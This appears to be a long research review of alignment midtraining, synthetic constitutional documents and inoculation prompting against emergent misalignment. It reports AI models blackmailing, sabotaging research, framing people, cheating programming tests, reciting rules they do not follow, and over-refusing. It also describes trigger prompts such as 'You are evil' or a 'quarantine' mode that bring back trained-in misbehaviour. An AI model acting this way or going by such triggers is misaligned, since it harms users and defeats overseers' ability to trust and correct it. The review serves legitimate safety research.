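|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 40 + 20 × 15 + 65 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 235 + 15 × 15 + 50 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 245 + 30 × 15 + 100 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 245 + 35 × 15 + 45 | 815 |
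| Aldren | 3 | 105 + 45 × 15 + 110 | 890 |

Only Kest is skilled enough, and Kest is also the cheapest, so the demonstrated answer fits both rules. Baines and colleagues call such demonstrations ambiguous. If Kest's daily rate were 45 coins instead of 20, its quote would be 780. The charter would still select Kest, but Coin would select Uvara. Kest would cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew, a ratio close to the average in the tests where the rules conflict.

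Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what documents could do here. For a set $D$ of demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_n$,

$$\frac{P(\text{charter} \mid D)}{P(\text{coin} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{charter})}{P(\text{coin})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid \text{charter})}{P(d_i \mid \text{coin})}$$

An ambiguous demonstration is equally likely under both rules, so even thousands of them would leave the odds where the documents had put them. Suppose, though, that the learner assumes dispatchers follow their rule 90% of the time and otherwise make the other rule's choice. Each conflicting demonstration that favours Coin then multiplies the odds of the charter over Coin by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Even if the documents had made the charter a thousand times more likely than Coin, four such demonstrations would make Coin the more likely rule.

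Neural networks don't calculate these odds, so this is only a guide. It suggests that documents should matter a great deal when the demonstrations fit several motives equally well, and much less once some demonstrations favour one motive.

### Giving the reasons in the demonstrations

The best evidence that reasons matter comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misbehaviour in three "honeypots", fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

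The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 conversations (some 30 million tokens) in which an assistant resists a very similar temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as to weigh uncertainty and respect established rules, which they removed before training. The assistant resisted in every conversation in both datasets, but it discussed its values and obligations more in the answers generated with the instruction. The best version of this data lowered the rate to 3%.

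In one answer written without the instruction, a system that inspects fishing boats dwells on the competitor's poor safety record, then declines to sabotage the competitor. In an answer to a different scenario, written with the instruction, the assistant observes that altering performance data would be falsification, says the metric used to judge it is inadequate, and decides to object through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations, so the improvement didn't come from more data. The answers written with the instruction may also have been better in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the reasons alone.

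In another dataset, which was less similar to the test, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one conversation, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant discusses tiered responses and the causes of an earlier blackout, and leaves the choice of threshold to the grid's operators and leadership. Three million tokens of this "difficult advice" brought the rate to about 1%, as did about 85 million tokens of honeypot conversations. When the researchers left out the last step of writing the data, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it, the rate was 19%.

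The model trained on difficult advice also behaved better in a broader automated assessment, where honeypot training had not helped. This improvement matters more than the honeypot scores. Anthropic trained the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

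### Documents about Claude's constitution

All of those experiments used chat examples, so they show that the content of training matters but don't test the effect of adding an earlier stage. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training base models on documents about the constitution before any chat training. Anthropic calls this synthetic document fine-tuning, but it comes at the same point in training as midtraining. The documents imitate blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and some are fiction about AI systems that behave well.

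The researchers suspected that chat-based safety training hadn't covered honeypots, and that models misbehaved in them because they continued the scene as a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents might help by changing what the model expects of AI systems in general.

Training on a large set of constitutional documents, with an emphasis on stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories about characters with good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and handling criticism calmly, cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens.

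Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote the documents as chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better, and invented less about it, than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Since the two versions contained nearly the same information, this is fairly good evidence that the document format helps a model learn facts about its intended character, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves.

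The fall from 65% to 19% is relative to a baseline model that was trained on neither the documents nor ordinary text in their place, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

To see whether the benefit lasted, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents. The shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others throughout. But the reinforcement learning environments targeted harmlessness, so they rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described. OpenAI found no consistent gain in chat or agentic tasks after reinforcement learning without safety training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat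 in environments that reward cheating.

Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. These results can't isolate the effect of documents, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and the later models received many changes at once.

A better-controlled pair of models exists outside Anthropic. Desiree Cho and colleagues midtrained one 120-billion-parameter model on equal parts constitutional documents and ordinary text, and another on only the ordinary text. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) took the difference between the two models' parameters and added it to the second model after that model's instruction tuning. The resulting model blackmailed in 1.2% of cases, and in 0.2% at the later checkpoint after reinforcement learning. The paper says this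 restored the gains from midtraining, which suggests that ordinary post-training had removed some of them. Baines and colleagues likewise report that Cho's models showed weaker benefits after supervised fine-tuning when they had to resist pressure.

Other researchers have adopted the sequence of documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trains a model on documents that describe a constitution's rules in various settings, then on answers whose reasoning considers those rules. It ends with 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the rewards come from a judge that checks each answer against the constitution.

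### Gemini 3 Flash

Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried a similar approach on Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. They wrote a short document listing traits they wanted the model to have, and a larger Gemini model used it to generate two kinds of training data. The first was midtraining documents, such as Reddit threads and emails, that describe Gemini showing the traits. The second was chats in which the assistant shows the traits while answering a single request for difficult advice.

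They chose four tests deliberately unlike those chats. In one, the model acts as a therapist while another model plays a client with escalating delusions. In another, an auditor model spends five turns trying to make the tested model violate a particular trait, changing tactics along the way. The remaining two give the model tools and a reason to misuse them. Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all four tests, slightly on some and substantially on others. Midtraining improved results on most of them and often added to the gains from fine-tuning. The model's general abilities barely changed.

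The documents helped here, but the demonstrations were more dependable. The documents were much better at teaching the model to name the traits when asked for, say, three important values. Early midtrained models could already list the traits but didn't yet reliably show them in conversation.

The team spent many weeks without a good result, and midtraining often badly damaged the model's general abilities. They think it helped to start from a pretrained model rather than a chat model. Midtraining a chat model could make it forget how to use tools, and it would then look safe in a test of whether it misuses them. Any study that measures agentic misbehaviour after midtraining needs to rule out lost tool use as the reason for a good safety score.

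They also found that a model can learn a trait too broadly. After training on examples in which the assistant asked for clarification, the model did so even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but together they rewarded asking every time. This resembles the over-refusal that comes from training on too many harmful prompts. The traits document that worked best also explained how to balance the traits against one another and when not to follow them, but the researchers didn't test the effect of this guidance separately.

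The model also picks up habits of style from the chats it is trained on. Removing chats in which the assistant opened by validating the user's feelings reduced such openings in the trained model from 26% to 20%, but didn't change how often it confirmed delusions. Midtraining documents avoid some of this because they contain no assistant answers to copy.

### What 164 conflicting demonstrations did

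Neither company's experiment shows whether the documents determined how the model interpreted its demonstrations, because the demonstrations already encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. The dispatch experiment separates the effect of the documents from that of the demonstrations.

Baines and colleagues midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. This was 47.5 million tokens of text, repeated four times and mixed with an equal amount of replay data. They midtrained a second model on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew, and a third, the control, on the same total amount of ordinary text. They then gave all three 100 million tokens of instruction tuning and two passes over 8,192 dispatch demonstrations.

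The table shows how often each model followed the charter when the two rules conflicted. Replacing 2% of the demonstrations means replacing 164.

| Midtraining documents | All ambiguous | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour the charter | All favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% | 98% |
| Ordinary text | 37% | 5% | 77% | 98% |
| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% | 92% |

The first column strongly supports the basic mechanism. Models trained on the same ambiguous demonstrations followed the charter either 90% or 5% of the time, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. The control model had the same amount of training, so the difference must come from the content of the documents.

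In the second column, 164 demonstrations undid nearly all of this. The charter documents still made an 8-point difference compared with ordinary text, but the model chose the cheapest crew 82% of the time. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised its charter choices only from 13% to 17%.

The results don't fully support Baines and colleagues' claim that 2% is enough to reverse the preference in either direction. The Coin model given 2% charter demonstrations still preferred the cheapest crew, by 46% to 38%, while the control chose it 9% of the time after the same demonstrations. So the Coin documents had a lasting effect of 37 percentage points. The model may have retained the Coin rule more easily because picking the lowest total is simpler than following the charter.

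The contamination was also larger than "two per cent" suggests. The other 98% of the demonstrations fit both rules equally well, so only the 164 could distinguish between the rules, and they all favoured Coin. By the Bayesian reasoning above, a good learner should switch. These few examples moved the control model anywhere from 5% to 77%, which shows how informative they were.

The paper gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one figure, 80,000 in the introduction and 180,000 in an appendix. Each demonstration has between 300 and 1,200 tokens, so all 164 must contain between about 49,000 and 197,000. The lowest count is therefore slightly too small, and the other two are possible. None of them is a good measure of the training signal, because the loss covered only the answers, which make up about 2% of the text, or roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens per pass. Fine-tuning also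 used a learning rate ten times as high as midtraining did, although it trained only a small set of added parameters. Comparing any of these counts with the 190 million tokens of documents makes the result look more dramatic than it is.

Most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared when 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% followed the charter and 10% followed Coin. Under the Bayesian formula, the conflicting demonstrations would cancel out, and the documents would determine which rule the model followed. But the model could fit this data best by mixing the two rules, and neither set of documents describes a mixture. Real fine-tuning data is written by many people with different habits, so it may well look more like this data than like demonstrations that are all ambiguous.

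### Saying one thing and doing another

The charter model trained on the 2% mixture still answered questions as if it followed the charter. It knew the rules about as well as the model trained only on ambiguous demonstrations, recited them about as readily, and expressed about the same preference for rules over profit. One question asked whether the next order should go to the supplier owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper supplier. An evaluation made up only of such questions would not have detected the change.

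The two models did respond differently to price. After ambiguous demonstrations alone, the charter model kept choosing the charter's crew as its price rose relative to the cheapest crew's, but after the 2% mixture, its charter choices fell steeply as the price gap grew. For a smaller model based on Gemma 3 27B, listing the rules in the prompt made a significant difference, but reminding it to act as an AI dispatcher or to follow the charter by name did not.

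Together with the Gemini results, this is a good reason not to judge midtraining by asking a model about its values. However, Baines and colleagues tested no jailbreaks, so the dispatch experiment doesn't show how well midtrained models resist unseen attacks. The midtrained models refused plain harmful requests about as often as GLM-4.5-Air without midtraining, and over-refusal rose somewhat.

### Scale and chance

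The effect of charter documents grew with their quantity. After ambiguous demonstrations, models based on Gemma 3 12B chose the charter's crew 18% of the time with a million tokens of documents, 39% with 5 million, 49% with 19 million and 65% with 50 million. The matched controls stayed between 18% and 29%. When 2% of demonstrations favoured Coin, all of these models chose the charter's crew less than 10% of the time.

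Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The controls based on Gemma 3 27B suggest how much results could vary by chance. Their midtraining included nothing about dispatchers, yet after the same demonstrations their charter choices ranged from 26% to 43%, depending on how much ordinary text they had been trained on. There are other odd results, such as the Coin-trained GLM model with 2% Coin demonstrations, where the scoring program couldn't read 38% of the answers. The fall from 90% to 13% is far too large to be noise of this kind, and it recurs in three sizes of model, but differences of ten or fifteen points need more caution.

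### Rules that no demonstration uses

The main hope for alignment documents is that a model will apply principles in situations its developers never demonstrated. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew, but the demonstrations depended on only five. The documents covered the other two, which were the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals.

In this test, every demonstration favoured the charter. All the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whatever they had read. When one of the other two rules decided the choice, GLM-4.5-Air followed it 53% of the time after charter documents and 19% after ordinary text, while Gemma 3 27B followed it 37% and 26% of the time. The GLM result is a real improvement, but the model still chose wrongly nearly half the time. Gemma's gap is smaller than the spread among its controls in the earlier test.

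Half of the charter documents contain worked examples, and Baines and colleagues suspected that these accounted for much of the gain. In one, a memo lists four crews that are tied on runs this year and days since their last run, and corrects an operator who overlooked the crew with the most deferrals, which is close to a demonstration. For the two undemonstrated rules, the researchers replaced the documents containing worked examples with the same amount of general description. They say this reduced the gain "by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma, which could mean either that those fractions of the gain remained or that they were lost. GLM kept about 25 of its 34 points on the first reading and about 9 on the second.

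In a related experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the researchers removed the worked examples for every rule from the documents, then trained the model on ambiguous demonstrations. Charter choices rose from 22% to only 37%, compared with 65% when the documents included examples. The remaining general descriptions still contained some specific cases. One explains which crew takes precedence when one has three deferrals and another has one. Purely abstract text might have done even worse.

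This result does not show that Claude's constitution would generalize just as poorly. A model cannot derive the deferral tie-break from the other six rules, so it has to remember that rule from the documents. But ordinary pretraining text is full of examples of what honesty requires, and a model can draw on them when it trains on a document that connects an assistant to honesty. Baines and colleagues chose a fictional world to keep such prior knowledge out, which makes their experiment cleaner but less like the case developers care about.

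### Reinforcement learning in place of demonstrations

For reinforcement learning, the researchers needed a model that could already reason, so they added the parameter changes from midtraining to a finished 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. They then rewarded the model for correct assignments in cases where both rules agree.

The documents' advantage may have fallen less than the drop from 34 points to 8 mentioned earlier, because in the full results it was 20 points after supervised practice (40% against 20%). After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the models mostly chose the cheapest crew, whatever they had read. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the charter model trained on 190 million tokens of documents, while its control trained on a 50-million-token version of the ordinary text.

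When the model could reason before answering, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, but the advantage then shrank slightly. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter word for word and used the rules to narrow the list of crews, then picked the cheapest anyway. It isn't clear whether it had forgotten some of the rules or disregarded them.

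Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers the model already produces. If a model finds the cheapest crew more reliably than the charter's crew, it will earn more of its early rewards that way, and training will favour that method. This would explain why the models ended up alike, but the experiment doesn't test it. The experiment also differs from Anthropic's, where the rewards favoured the conduct the documents described. Rewards that favour neither of two motives may be enough to erode the one taught earlier.

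### Python 4

A second invented setting, a version of Python called "Python 4", produced a more surprising failure. Midtraining documents described eight of its rules. The later coding examples used four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons, but not the other four, such as writing AND in capitals. The table shows how often models used the four rules found only in the documents on problems written to require them.

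| Model and Python 4 documents | Before coding examples | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, 22 million tokens | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 56 million tokens | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 40 million tokens | 40.6% | 27.7% | 10.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 200 million tokens | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

Control models almost never used these rules, so the other models clearly learned them from the documents. Training on coding examples of the other four rules then made the models use these rules less, even though the examples never contradicted them and just didn't call for them. If values behave the same way, safety examples that cover half of a constitution could make a model follow the other half less reliably. The last two rows are somewhat reassuring because GLM-4.5-Air, when trained on five times as many document tokens, used the rules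 almost five times as often after 1,024 examples.

Ordinary coding scores did not reveal the problem. Models with more training solved more of the tasks whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules, but almost always without using those rules, for instance by multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the new operator. Similarly, a model that completes a task without doing anything wrong may have used an approach to which the relevant rule never applied.

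Reinforcement learning gave a different result here than in the dispatch task. A version of Gemma 4 31B, made in the same way as the dispatch model and warmed up on 512 examples, used the undemonstrated rules more often as training went on. Its use of them levelled off at about 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%. Unlike the models in the table, it had barely used any of the rules before its warmup, so its use of them had less room to fall.

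### Repeating an earlier study

The idea that documents determine what a model learns from demonstrations comes from *Model Spec Midtraining*, a 2026 paper by Chloe Li and four co-authors. Baines and colleagues repeated two of its experiments, reconstructing the parts of the method that Li's team hadn't released.

In the first, one set of documents connects a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and another connects it with America. The model then trains on answers that favour cream cheese. If the documents affect what the model learns from those answers, it should come to care more about affordability in one case and about America in the other. Documents about America might make a model more pro-American by themselves, however, so Baines and colleagues calculated

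$$\big[T(\text{documents, cheese}) - T(\text{cheese})\big] - \big[T(\text{documents}) - T(\text{neither})\big]$$

where $T$ is the model's score for the value in question. The first bracket is the effect of the documents when the model also trains on the cheese answers, and the second is their effect when it doesn't. A positive result means that the two kinds of training do more together than separately.

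Six models were tested with each of the two values, affordability and America. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Gemma and Granite showed some effect for both values, while Qwen showed none for either. The largest effect for affordability, 0.199, was in Mistral-Nemo, which showed no effect for America. The mechanism therefore works in some models, but a developer couldn't assume it would work in a new one.

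The second experiment tests agentic misbehaviour such as blackmail, so it is more relevant to safety than the crew-assignment experiment. Two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters trained on about 10,000 demonstrations of behaviour that fits a written specification, either with or without first training on documents about the specification. In the released versions of Qwen2.5, the misbehaviour rate was 48% after demonstrations alone and 3% after documents followed by demonstrations. For Qwen3 the rates were 14% and 11%, a smaller difference because demonstrations alone had already removed most of the misbehaviour.

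Baines and colleagues then trained their own versions with some of the demonstrations replaced by ones that violate the specification. With 2% replaced, misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% with the midtraining documents, and from 44% to 65% without them. This resembles accidental contamination more closely than the dispatch task does, because the other 98% of the demonstrations supported the specification rather than being ambiguous. The documents still cut misbehaviour by about half, but the bad demonstrations made the midtrained model about five times as likely to misbehave. With 20% replaced, its rate reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the demonstrations were replaced.

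The original paper had presented midtraining as more robust to bad demonstrations. Baines and colleagues trace the difference to the starting point of a curve in one of that paper's figures. The curve begins at about 50% misbehaviour for Qwen2.5 with documents and no bad demonstrations, but another figure in the paper gives 5% for the same condition, and the released model scores about 3%. A curve that starts at 50% has little room to rise, so it makes the documents look more protective than they were.

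## Marking unsafe behaviour as exceptional before it is trained in

Post-training data can teach both good and bad habits. A set of solved programming problems, for instance, might contain skilful code alongside tricks that pass the automatic tests without solving the problem. Developers can't always find the bad examples, and removing them may deprive the model of useful skills. In the dispatch experiments, midtraining documents offered little protection once a few demonstrations favoured the wrong rule. Another approach is to let the model learn the bad behaviour while trying to keep it from becoming the default.

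### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that narrowly harmful training can cause, also appears much more on some test questions than on others, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

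One plausible reason is that the examples fit more than one rule, as the ambiguous dispatch demonstrations did. An assistant that tells a parent to put college savings into obscure cryptocurrencies could be following the rule "give bad financial advice" or the rule "harm the user". A model that learns the second rule will also do harm when asked about medicine or its own goals.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

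In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that openly requests the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when they deploy the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025, both in papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took training examples in which the model cheats on programming tests and added an instruction to cheat in that way. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that the method can keep a model from learning one trait while it still learns another. In one experiment, all their training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

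Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change globally. This fits the earlier point that a token produces a smaller gradient when the model already gives it a high probability. The original work on emergent misalignment contained a clue to the method. A forum post on the method, also called *Inoculation prompting*, points out that training on insecure code didn't cause misalignment in that work when the prompt requested the code for educational purposes.

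The method takes few resources, and Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). But the model still learns the unsafe behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a prompt about a malicious assistant, then brought the misalignment back with the prompt "You are evil". Even "You write secure code" brought some of it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that other remedies, such as diluting the bad data with harmless data or training on good conduct afterwards, can also leave similar triggers.

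The method's benefit is also hard to measure. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, found that any fixed prompt used in training, even an arbitrary one, can tie what the model learns to that prompt. This weakens wanted traits as well as unwanted ones when the prompt is absent. Rewording the prompt from example to example reduces the problem.

### Building the context in midtraining

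O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to build a firmer boundary with a new token called the quarantine token. A user's prompt may happen to evoke the meaning of an ordinary word. A new token avoids this problem because it has no meaning at first, and developers can also prevent the model from writing it. But a token without meaning makes a poor inoculation, so they used midtraining to give it one. O'Brien explained in a forum comment that they started the project because alignment pretraining had failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

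The researchers first generated documents about three kinds of misconduct: risky advice, rogue behaviour such as deception, and misuse, in which the AI serves a malicious user. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights. The AI, in quarantine mode, suggests rest, ibuprofen and ice. In a note, a researcher explains that the AI would normally send the user for emergency care, and that this mode exists to bring out bad behaviour for study.

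The researchers midtrained the 120-billion-parameter base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million of replay data. They excluded the quarantine token from the loss, so the model learned to respond to it but not to write it. A copy trained with the token included in the loss was markedly less safe, and nobody has explained why.

The researchers next trained the model for chat on 200,000 conversations that never mentioned the token. They then fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Each conversation had one of 64 system prompts that placed the assistant in quarantine mode. They also made versions with the answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse, to see whether harmless habits would spread when harmful ones didn't. The system prompt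 in the tests was only "You are an AI assistant."

### Results with 120 billion parameters

On 280 new questions, the model midtrained on all three kinds of misconduct gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for its counterpart without midtraining. Its average misalignment on six broader tests was 17%, compared with 41%. These figures are averages over the five versions of the advice data. The harmless styles still appeared in answers outside quarantine mode, so some of what the model learned in that mode carried over. General ability stayed about the same.

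The broader average combines questions about the model's goals and conduct with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests, and a scenario in which almost no model misbehaved, so it is not an attack success rate. The chat training used general conversation, science and programming data, with no dedicated safety data. The experiment therefore can't show whether refusals learned in safety fine-tuning would extend to unseen attack styles.

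Midtraining can change which lessons a model generalizes, but here inoculation prompting, which adds a short instruction to the training prompt, worked at least as well without the extra stage of training on 300 million tokens of documents. With 64 paraphrases of a prompt asking for dangerous advice, it reduced risky advice more than any of the midtraining mixtures did and left about as much broader misalignment. Writing in capital letters and in verse also carried over more fully with inoculation prompting, while German and Shakespearean English carried over about equally under both methods.

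Midtraining might still help when developers don't know exactly what bad behaviour their data contains. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, inoculating against realistic examples of cheating worked only with prompts similar to the one used to generate the data. O'Brien and colleagues found that documents about rogue behaviour or misuse also reduced misalignment after fine-tuning on risky advice, although neither set of documents focused on advice. They didn't test whether an equally indirect inoculation prompt would have worked.

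### How much the documents' content mattered

Three more sets of documents covered harmless subjects. In one, the AI relates every question to baking when it is in quarantine mode, and in another, it relates every question to the Golden Gate Bridge. In the third, the AI behaves well whether or not it is in quarantine mode. The table gives the average reduction in misalignment, in percentage points.

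| Subject of the midtraining documents | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 31.5 | 20.25 |
| Harmless subjects | 9.33 | 13.33 |

If both rows use the same baseline, documents about harmless subjects produced about two-thirds of the broader reduction, but less than a third of the reduction in risky advice. Much of the broader benefit may therefore come from having a distinctive training context, whatever the documents describe. A model trained with the same system prompts, but with the token's name spelled out in ordinary text, showed no reduction, so the prompts alone don't explain the benefit. But that model lacked both the midtraining and the new token, so midtraining another model on 600 million tokens of ordinary text and then giving it the new token would help separate their effects.

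Documents that quoted the AI's bad answers reduced misalignment more than documents that only described such behaviour, though both kinds helped. Examples also helped more than descriptions with the dispatch charter.

### Prompts that reactivate the behaviour

When the researchers put the quarantine token back into the system prompt, misalignment rose to about the level of the comparison model trained with the same prompts. The harmless styles became only slightly more common. As intended, midtraining had hidden the bad behaviour behind the token without removing it. However, ordinary words could also bring it out. The table shows results for system prompts that put the assistant in a "mode" named with an English word.

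| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Midtrained, no mode | 21% | 17% |
| Midtrained, "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| Midtrained, "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| Midtrained, "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |
| No midtraining, no mode | 49% | 41% |

The word "quarantine" removed nearly all the protection, even though the researchers had kept the ordinary English word out of the documents. The model may have inferred a connection from what the documents described, or it may have responded to the form of the prompt, which closely resembled the fine-tuning prompts. None of these prompts had any effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice.

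This is a serious weakness, because a new token was meant to avoid the accidental triggers of inoculation prompting. O'Brien and colleagues ran these tests only on the midtrained model, so the tests don't show which method leaks more.

### Quantity of documents and size of model

More documents didn't always help. Ten million tokens had little effect, and misalignment was lowest at 300 million. With 1.8 billion tokens, the model gave risky advice 38% of the time and scored 26% on the broader tests, which was still better than no midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn conditional statements poorly. Past a certain point, more documents may teach the misconduct better than they teach that it is confined to one mode.

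In this series, the model trained on 300 million tokens scored 26% and 19%, compared with 21% and 17% for the main model. Both models were trained on the same amount of data, generated in the same way, so a difference of five points may be due to chance.

The method didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family. In a 550-billion-parameter one, broader misalignment fell significantly but risky advice hardly changed, and documents about harmless subjects worked about as well as documents about unsafe behaviour. The researchers had tuned the quantity and subjects of the documents on the 120-billion-parameter model, so the results for that model probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The method might work better on the other models with settings tuned for each of them.

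### Reinforcement learning

Unlike fine-tuning, which gives a model bad answers to copy, reinforcement learning rewards bad answers that the model produces itself. O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,400 of the advice questions, placed the model in quarantine mode and had another model reward dangerous answers. Midtrained models often attributed their advice to a special mode, but they couldn't write the token, so they made up names such as "elcome mode". The researchers gave these answers no reward because they wanted to test what the model had learned from its documents, rather than an excuse it could write into the answer.

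Without intervention, misalignment rose almost to the maximum on both risky advice and the broader tests. In the model midtrained on all three kinds of misconduct, misalignment outside quarantine mode stayed near the minimum in every run. Misalignment spread in at least one run with inoculation prompting, and in at least one run with each of the other sets of documents.

This is the best result for midtraining in the study, but all of these runs started from the same midtrained model. When the researchers midtrained another model on a fresh 300 million tokens and repeated the reinforcement learning, the protection was much weaker. They conclude that whether midtraining creates a lasting boundary depends partly on chance. Each run also stopped after 2,000 steps, and misalignment could begin several hundred steps earlier in one run than in another, so a low final score may mean only that the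 behaviour hadn't yet taken hold.

A second environment also rewarded the model for obeying formatting instructions, such as avoiding exclamation marks. Models trained with either method still followed such instructions outside quarantine mode, but inoculation prompting contained the bad advice better. When test questions included formatting instructions, misalignment barely changed in the inoculation-prompted models but rose appreciably in the midtrained ones, which had apparently come to treat the instructions as another cue for bad behaviour.

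The models also responded more to the presence of the token than to the meaning of the sentence around it. When the prompt said that the assistant was *not* in quarantine mode, one run was misaligned on both sets of questions, another still gave risky advice, and the third was only partly better on both.

### Teaching the token its meaning later

A new token can acquire a meaning without midtraining. Africa and Holmes froze finished models of about 30 billion parameters and trained only the vectors that represent a new token, using about a thousand pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer had the unwanted trait and the other didn't. They then fine-tuned each model on harmful data with the token as the entire system prompt, and removed the token before testing. Half of the fine-tuning data were clean examples without the token, a technique they took from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't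 Inoculate Everything*. Africa also worked on the quarantine study.

After fine-tuning on extreme-sports advice, researchers put an English request for the bad behaviour in the system prompt. A Qwen model inoculated with English prompts and clean examples gave misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the model inoculated with the token. On sports and finance, none of 21 typed prompts made the token-trained models noticeably more dangerous than the original models. The clean examples alone don't explain this. A model trained with a control token, which kept the starting values of the word "thing", saw the same examples, but typing something that looked like that token brought the trait back.

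The method failed on flattery and harassment, and an OLMo model lost part of a wanted trait. An attacker with access to the weights could also find a prompt that at least partly restored the bad behaviour in two of the three models. Nobody has tested the midtrained and late-trained tokens on the same model and data, so the difference in leakage may not be due to when each token acquired its meaning.

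Late inoculation also works on models that have already undergone alignment pretraining. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared two such 6.9-billion-parameter models with an ordinary one. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in all three, so the earlier training did not measurably change the effect.
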